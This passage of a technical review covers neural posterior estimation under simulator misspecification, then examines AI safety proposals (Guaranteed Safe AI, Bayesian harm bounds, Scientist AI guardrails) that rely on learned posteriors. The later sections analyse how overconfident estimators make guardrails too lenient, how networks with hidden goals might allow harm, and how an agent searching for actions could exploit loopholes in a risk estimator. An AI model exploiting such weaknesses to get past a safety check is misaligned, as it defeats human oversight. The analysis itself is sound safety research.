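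Checking a single observation detects only some problems. In the Gaussian example, 95% of simulated observations lie within 2.77 of zero. If the real noise has a standard deviation of 2, only 22% of real observations fall outside that range, and the 95% intervals for the rest have 84% coverage. A hundred real observations would easily reveal the problem, because their variance would be about 5 instead of 2.

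Some errors cannot be detected from the data. Suppose the real parameters average −1 instead of 0, and the instrument adds 1 to every reading. The observations then have exactly the distribution the simulator predicts, but the exact posterior's 95% interval contains the true parameter only 71% of the time.

If a check finds a mismatch, the best response is to improve the simulator, for instance by making the noise level another unknown parameter. Several methods instead add an error term for each summary and infer these errors together with the parameters. Kelly and colleagues describe versions in which an error term far from zero identifies a summary the simulator cannot match. These methods usually need extra computation for each dataset. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) points out that many robust methods lose amortization for this reason, or because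 they use the observed data in training.

### Calibrating on real observations with known parameters

Sometimes a researcher can measure the true parameters for a few real observations, perhaps with a slower or more invasive instrument. Wehenkel, Gamella and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-based Inference through Data-driven Calibration*, use such pairs in a method called RoPE. *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes its stages:

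1. Train an NPE network on simulations, including a part that summarizes the data.
2. Adjust the summarizing part on the real pairs, so that it also works for real observations.
3. Match a batch of new real observations to fresh simulations with similar summaries. Optimal transport, a method for pairing two sets of points at the lowest total distance, gives each real observation a set of weights over the simulations.
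4. Average the network's posteriors for the matched simulations, using these weights.

The averaging accounts for uncertainty about which simulation corresponds to a real observation. In the Gaussian example, a real observation y with noise variance 4 is equivalent to a simulated x plus extra noise of variance 3. Given y, the matching x has mean 0.4y and variance 1.2. Averaging the simulator's posteriors over x gives mean y/5 and variance 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, which is the correct posterior for the real noise.

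This works because y is assumed to depend on the parameter only through x. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) notes that this assumption fails, for example, when the simulator ignores a parameter that affects the real data. It also notes that RoPE needs a batch of new observations at once, so RoPE is unsuitable when they arrive one at a time.

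Wehenkel and colleagues report that RoPE gave calibrated and informative credible intervals on four synthetic problems and two real ones with known parameters. The real problems provide the most direct evidence for any of the recent methods, because they test the intervals against the true parameters of real data. Small batches may be a problem. *MA-SBI* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reimplemented RoPE and found that it broke down on SLCP with three test observations. The reimplementation left out one of RoPE's steps, so this is weak evidence about the original.

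A researcher with at least 19 real pairs can also use them for conformal calibration at the 95% level. This guarantees expected coverage on similar real data without RoPE's assumption about x and y, but it does not correct the center of the posterior. Neither approach is possible for problems like the Seattle influenza outbreak, where nobody can observe the true rates.

### Training on real observations without known parameters

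Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, need real observations but not their parameters. Their method rests on a rearrangement of Bayes' rule:

p(x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(θ | x)

The left-hand side does not depend on θ, so the right-hand side must be the same for every θ. If a network's posterior replaces the exact one, the ratio generally varies with θ. The self-consistency loss is the variance of the log ratio over parameters drawn from the network's posterior, and training adds it to the usual NPE loss.

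If the likelihood is known, the loss is zero only for the simulator's exact posterior, wherever the real data come from. Training on real data therefore improves the network where it would otherwise extrapolate, without changing the posterior it is meant to learn. For the same reason, the method does not correct errors in the simulator itself.

Mishra and colleagues first tested the added loss on a ten-dimensional version of the Gaussian example. They trained on 1,024 simulations and 32 unlabeled observations centered on 3 in every coordinate. Ordinary NPE failed completely once the test observations were centered on 2 or more, although about 3% of simulated observations lie at least that far out. With the added loss, the posterior was almost exact, even for observations further out than any training data. As few as four unlabeled observations clearly improved the results.

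They also modeled air traffic from 15 European countries to the United States. Ordinary NPE was highly inaccurate for many countries. After self-consistency training on data from eight of them, the posteriors agreed closely with MCMC for all but one country.

These results mainly measure distance from the simulator's exact posterior, so they do not show how often the intervals contain the true parameters. The loss also unhelpfully penalizes excess width more than overconfidence. In the Gaussian example, it is 0.125 for the overconfident estimator, which reports 0.5, and 0.5 for the overly wide one, which reports 1.

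Self-consistency training works less well if the likelihood is unknown and a second network has to estimate it. The two networks can then be consistent with each other but both wrong. For example, the self-consistency loss is zero if the posterior network returns the prior and the likelihood network returns a constant. Adding the usual training losses prevents this, and self-consistency still helped in the experiments, but the errors were larger than with a known likelihood, especially in the posterior's standard deviation. If the likelihood is known, importance weighting or MCMC can also recover the simulator's posterior, so the main advantage of self-consistency training is that each new observation still takes only one pass through the network.

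New kinds of data may keep arriving after training. In *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner (2026) train a network on simulations, then apply the self-consistency loss to one real dataset after another. On both a regression problem with ten datasets and the air traffic data, simple retraining made the network worse on earlier datasets, and its overall accuracy fell below that of the network trained only on simulations.

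They tested two ways to prevent this: including a few old observations in later training, and penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier datasets. Keeping old observations worked better, while the penalty was only slightly better than simulation-only training on the regression problem. Neither was necessary for eight datasets on human decision-making, probably because those datasets were similar. Their approach also requires a known likelihood, and they measured distance from MCMC instead of coverage.

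### Giving the data less weight

A researcher who suspects that the simulator is wrong can also let the data count for less. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power β:

p_β(θ | x) ∝ p(θ) p(x | θ)^β

If β is 1, this is the ordinary posterior, and as β approaches 0, it approaches the prior. *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation* (Sun, Nicholls and Lee, 2026) trains one network that takes x and β as input, so a researcher can try many values of β without retraining or running MCMC.

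Sun and colleagues obtain the training data in two ways. The first generates new pairs of parameters and data from a tempered version of their joint distribution, using a learned model of how the log density changes. The second reuses ordinary simulated pairs and weights each pair by r^(β−1), where r is the ratio of likelihood to evidence from an NRE classifier. Another version uses a learned likelihood. They prove that the variance of the classifier-based weights is finite if β is between 0.5 and 1 and the ratio is exact.

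In the Gaussian example, tempering is equivalent to assuming a noise variance of 1/β, so a β of 0.25 gives the correct posterior for real noise with a standard deviation of 2. This β is outside the proven range, and the weights have infinite variance there. Mixing shuffled pairs into the training set keeps the weights bounded for any β from 0 to 1.

The table shows what different approaches would achieve in this example.

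| Approach, with real noise of 2 | Center of interval | 95% interval extends | Coverage of the true parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator that reports 0.5 | x/2 | ±0.98 | 62% |
| Simulator's exact posterior | x/2 | ±1.39 | 78% |
| Tempered posterior, β = 0.5 | x/3 | ±1.60 | 91% |
| Tempered posterior, β = 0.25 | x/5 | ±1.75 | 95% |
| Conformal calibration on many real pairs | x/2 | ±2.19 | 95% |

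On four benchmark problems, the networks' samples were broadly comparable to those from slower methods for the same tempered posteriors. They were less accurate for some values of β and for posteriors with complicated shapes. These comparisons do not measure coverage. Sun and colleagues warn that reweighting offers limited protection against severe misspecification, because it cannot add kinds of data the simulator never produces.

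They applied the reweighting method to real recordings from neurons, with β at 0.1, 1 and 2. The posteriors for single parameters changed only modestly, which they interpret as stability. But if the data were informative, lowering β from 2 to 0.1 should make a roughly normal posterior up to 4.5 times as wide. Either the recordings contain little information about most of these parameters, or the network has not learned the effect of β.

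The main difficulty is choosing β. Researchers who have real pairs can pick the value that gives correct coverage. Otherwise, they have to judge how wrong the simulator might be, and reporting the intervals for several values is better than relying on one. If the simulator in the Gaussian example were right, the interval for a β of 0.25 would have 97% coverage and be 26% wider than necessary.

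## Relying on a learned posterior in AI safety proposals

Some researchers propose using learned posteriors to keep powerful AI systems from causing harm. A network would estimate how likely an action is to cause harm, and other software would block the action if the risk is too high. If the posterior is too narrow, the network could underestimate the risk, and the software could allow a harmful action.

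### Guarantees relative to a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model predicts how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification. The guarantee holds relative to the world model. It can be a formal proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges to such a bound as computation increases.

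Engineers can write a world model by hand for an aircraft controller, but probably not for a system that interacts with the whole economy, where they would have to learn the model from data. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations, and suggest inferring a posterior over theories of the world instead of a single theory. Computing the exact posterior usually takes too much computation, so one option is to train a large neural network to sample from it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the network to converge to the exact posterior as its size or training time increases. They propose training it further while the system is in use, or at least estimating its error by sampling.

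"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Probabilistic inference that converges only in the limit is at level 6. Strong guarantees need level 8 or higher, where a formula gives how much remains unchecked after a finite computation. For neural posterior estimation, the theorems of Frazier and colleagues and of Laplante and colleagues do not yet provide a usable formula of this kind. A better verifier would not be enough by itself, because errors in a learned world model carry over to any proof about it.

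### Bounding harm with the exact posterior

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive bounds on harm that a verifier could use. They imagine a committee whose members each believe a different theory of the world, one of which is true. The average of the members' risk estimates can be too low if the member with the true theory is in the minority. Using the highest estimate is always safe, but it could let a single far-fetched theory block almost every action. They therefore take the highest estimate among the theories that remain plausible.

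The main result does not require independent data. Its method ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the highest risk estimate from the theories kept. For example, if the true theory has a prior probability of 10% and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.5%.

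These bounds use the exact posterior, and a small error in it can change them greatly. Suppose one theory has a posterior probability of 98% and predicts no harm, while another has 2% and predicts a 50% chance of harm. With α at 1%, both theories are included and the bound is 50%. If a network assigns the dangerous theory 0.1% instead of 2%, that theory is excluded and the bound falls to zero.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested their bounds on an agent that repeatedly chose among ten actions and "died" if a reward exceeded a limit. There were only 1,024 possible reward rules, so they could update the posterior exactly. With α close to 0, the guardrail prevented most deaths but rejected almost all actions. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and deaths were frequent. Even without approximation error, then, there was a difficult trade-off between preventing deaths and allowing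 actions. They list estimating the posterior efficiently and correcting for the estimator's errors as open problems. They suggest amortized inference for the estimation, but note that approximating the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

### A predictor that vetoes risky outputs

Scientist AI is a proposed system that would predict what happens in the world without having goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that such a system should remain uncertain about how the world works, including what people intend, and act conservatively given that uncertainty. According to the paper, this requires advances in efficient Bayesian machine learning. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that the research organization LawZero was still developing in March 2026. One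 component estimates probabilities and another generates hypotheses for it to evaluate.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal argument for the design. A network estimates the posterior probability that a statement is true in a given context. Its training data separate facts from claims, so a document asserting X counts as evidence that someone asserted X, while X itself remains uncertain. The exact posterior is the only minimum of the training objective, and training never rewards the network for how its predictions affect the world.

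The same network then acts as a guardrail. Before the system releases an output, the network estimates the probability of harm if the output is released, p₁, and if it is withheld, p₀. The system withholds the output if the excess log-odds of harm reach a threshold:

log[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − log[p₀/(1 − p₀)] ≥ threshold

Negative differences count as zero.

### A 1% risk reported as 0.05%

Serious harm is usually rare, so the tail of the posterior matters most for a guardrail. In the Gaussian example, the exact posterior puts 1% of its probability on parameters more than 1.645 above the mean. The estimator that reports a standard deviation of 0.5 puts about 0.05% there, a twentieth as much, even though its 95% intervals still have 83% coverage.

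The effect of an overconfident posterior grows over many decisions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1% and there are 100 steps, this lower bound is 37%. If an overconfident network estimated ε as 0.05%, the stated guarantee would be 95%.

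The guardrail compares two probabilities, and overconfidence can distort both. Suppose harm occurs when the parameter exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 if the system releases an output, or by more than 2.185 if it withholds the output. The table shows this case with and without a lower limit on probabilities, which Bengio, Richardson and colleagues use to keep the log-odds finite. They do not specify the limit's value, so the table uses 0.1% as an illustration. In the last row, harm when the system withholds the output comes from a separate cause, whose probability the network estimates correctly.

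| Case | Exact risk, withheld and released | Narrow estimator's risk, withheld and released | Exact excess log-odds | Reported excess log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same parameter determines both risks | 0.1% and 1% | 0.0006% and 0.05% | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Same, with a lower limit of 0.1% | 0.1% and 1% | 0.1% and 0.1% | 2.3 | 0 |
| Separate background risk | 0.1% and 1.1% | 0.1% and 0.15% | 2.4 | 0.4 |

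With a threshold of 1, the system would withhold the output in all three cases if it used the exact posterior. With the narrow estimator, it would withhold it only in the first case, where the estimator shrinks the smaller probability more and so exaggerates the difference. Overconfidence can therefore make this guardrail either too strict or too lenient.

### The margin for error

Claim 4.18 in the paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describes how to allow for an imperfect network. Suppose the network's probability is within δ of the exact posterior's for all but a fraction β of queries. To check that the exact probability is below 1%, the system should require the network's probability to be below 1% minus δ. For a randomly chosen query, the chance that this check passes even though the exact probability is 1% or higher is then less than β.

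The claim assumes that the network converges to the exact posterior on the kinds of queries it will receive in use. This assumption concerns the limit of training, so it does not provide δ or β for any actual network. The paper leaves measuring this error to future work and acknowledges that a network may still be overconfident on rare queries after finite training. That matters because β is a fraction of all queries, so if one query in 1,000 is dangerous, a β of 0.1% could include every dangerous query.

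A further problem is that δ measures differences in probability, while the guardrail uses log-odds. Reporting 0.05% instead of 1% is an error of less than one percentage point but 3.0 in log-odds. For an event with a true probability of 0.1%, the Gaussian estimator's error is only 0.1 points but 5.1 in log-odds. Using a single δ for all events does not work well either. The estimator's error reaches 8.3 points for some events of the form "the parameter exceeds this value," and subtracting 8.3 points from a 1% limit gives a negative threshold, so the system would withhold every output. A useful margin would have to be in log-odds and based on tests with events as rare as the harms in question.

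### Honest mistakes and hidden goals

The paper's safety theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a network whose errors systematically allow harm, as if it had a hidden goal. It calls a network dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than an acceptable amount, compared with always withholding. The theorem states

probability of a dangerous network ≤ C × R

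R is the largest fraction of networks that are dangerous at any level of loss before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction at a given level of loss. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 conversation turns each, and the guardrail has to miss the danger every time. If 1% of networks make any given one of these 10,000 errors and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is 10^−20,000. They offer this as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

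The paper explicitly excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. Many errors of an overconfident posterior would fall under this exclusion, but honest mistakes can also share a cause. A network that is too confident about rare events could make the same error on all 10,000 turns without any hidden goal. If 1% of networks had this flaw, close to 1% could err on every turn.

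Such a network could meet the paper's definition of dangerous, which depends on the added risk and not on its cause. The theorem would then apply, but the argument that C is small would be less convincing. That argument relies on training never rewarding harmful outcomes, and overfitting can cause overconfidence without any such reward. The usual log loss also only weakly discourages errors about rare events. Reporting 0.05% for a 1% event adds 0.02 to the expected loss, about as much as reporting 60% for a 50% event. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of how rare dangerous networks are could fail if the harmful errors lie in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

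### How far the evidence on coverage carries over

The benchmarks in this field do not show that a general predictor would be overconfident. Most involve only a few parameters, and some show no overconfidence. A general predictor would be trained very differently and would have to answer questions about almost anything.

In benchmarks, trained NPE networks are often overconfident even though the exact posterior minimizes the NPE loss. A training objective with the right minimum therefore does not guarantee that a network's errors are small or in the safe direction. NPE also has an advantage over a general predictor, because its simulator can generate any number of questions with known answers for training and testing.

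A general predictor assigns probabilities to statements, so the relevant test is calibration. About 5% of the statements it assigns a probability of 5% should be true. Coverage is a special case of calibration, since "the parameter lies in this 95% interval" is a statement assigned a probability of 95%.

Good calibration, like expected coverage, does not show that the predictions are informative. Developers would also need to measure how informative the predictions are, and to test calibration separately for different kinds of queries, especially those the guardrail depends on.

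Checking the probabilities of rare events also takes many cases with known answers. If a network gives 300 independent statements a probability of 0.05% each and none is true, a developer can rule out a true rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Confirming that the rate is no higher than 0.05% takes about 6,000 statements, all false. Conformal guarantees also need known answers from the same process as the real queries. For a catastrophe that has never happened, developers could test only on milder or simulated harms and would have to assume that the results carry over.

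Even an exact posterior can miss a hazard if its data or model is inadequate, which is again the problem of misspecification. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues treat this as a separate question. They also require the guardrail to be adequate when it uses the exact posterior, because many releases with acceptable individual risks could together pose an unacceptable risk.

### Conservative margins, abstention and more computation

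In response to the concern about approximate posteriors, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that their accuracy results hold only in the limit, as is common in learning theory. They recommend that a real system use conservative thresholds and abstain when its uncertainty is large. They also argue that approximation errors do not by themselves give the network an incentive to steer events. This is a good reply to the worry about hidden goals, but an overconfident network can allow harm even if it has no such goals.

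Conservative thresholds help. In the last row of the table, any threshold of 0.4 or less would lead the system to withhold the output despite the narrow posterior. But with a lower threshold the system would also withhold more harmless outputs, and nobody knows how low the threshold needs to be without measurements of the network's error.

Abstaining under uncertainty helps only if the network estimates its uncertainty well, and an overconfident network underestimates it. The paper suggests developing a separate estimator of the error in the predicted risk, so that the threshold can adapt to that error. The network could also estimate the probability of a statement such as "the exact posterior probability of harm is below 1%," which is definitely true or false given the prior and the data. But these estimates would come from the same network whose accuracy is in question, so they need a calibration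 test too.

Withholding an action must also be safe. The paper assumes that doing nothing is the conservative choice and says that other situations need a separate analysis. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose controller cannot switch off while the car is moving. They recommend monitoring the world model while the system runs and having a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state.

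Safety margins become less reliable if an agent searches for actions that pass the check. Suppose the network makes a serious error on 0.1% of possible actions. If the errors are independent, an agent that tries 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of finding at least one. Gloeckler and colleagues showed that deliberately chosen changes to the data can distort an amortized posterior far more than random changes. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues raise the same concern about an agent that learns to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator. The later Scientist AI paper leaves adversarial queries outside its scope.

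Extra computation for each query can make the estimates more accurate. In *Scientist AI*, a component called the Explainer proposes sets of statements that might help answer a query, such as the steps of a proof. The network estimates the probabilities of these statements, and the system averages the resulting answers over several sets. This can help with questions that are hard to answer in one step. But the probabilities all come from the same network, so averaging over more sets reduces random variation without removing an error that affects every estimate. The average can also miss a rare route to harm if the Explainer never proposes it.

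Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest sequential Monte Carlo, which can correct the network's errors by reweighting the theories the network proposes, much as importance weighting does in gravitational-wave astronomy. It has the same limits as importance weighting. A computer must be able to evaluate each theory's likelihood, and the method can miss a dangerous theory if the network gives it almost no probability.
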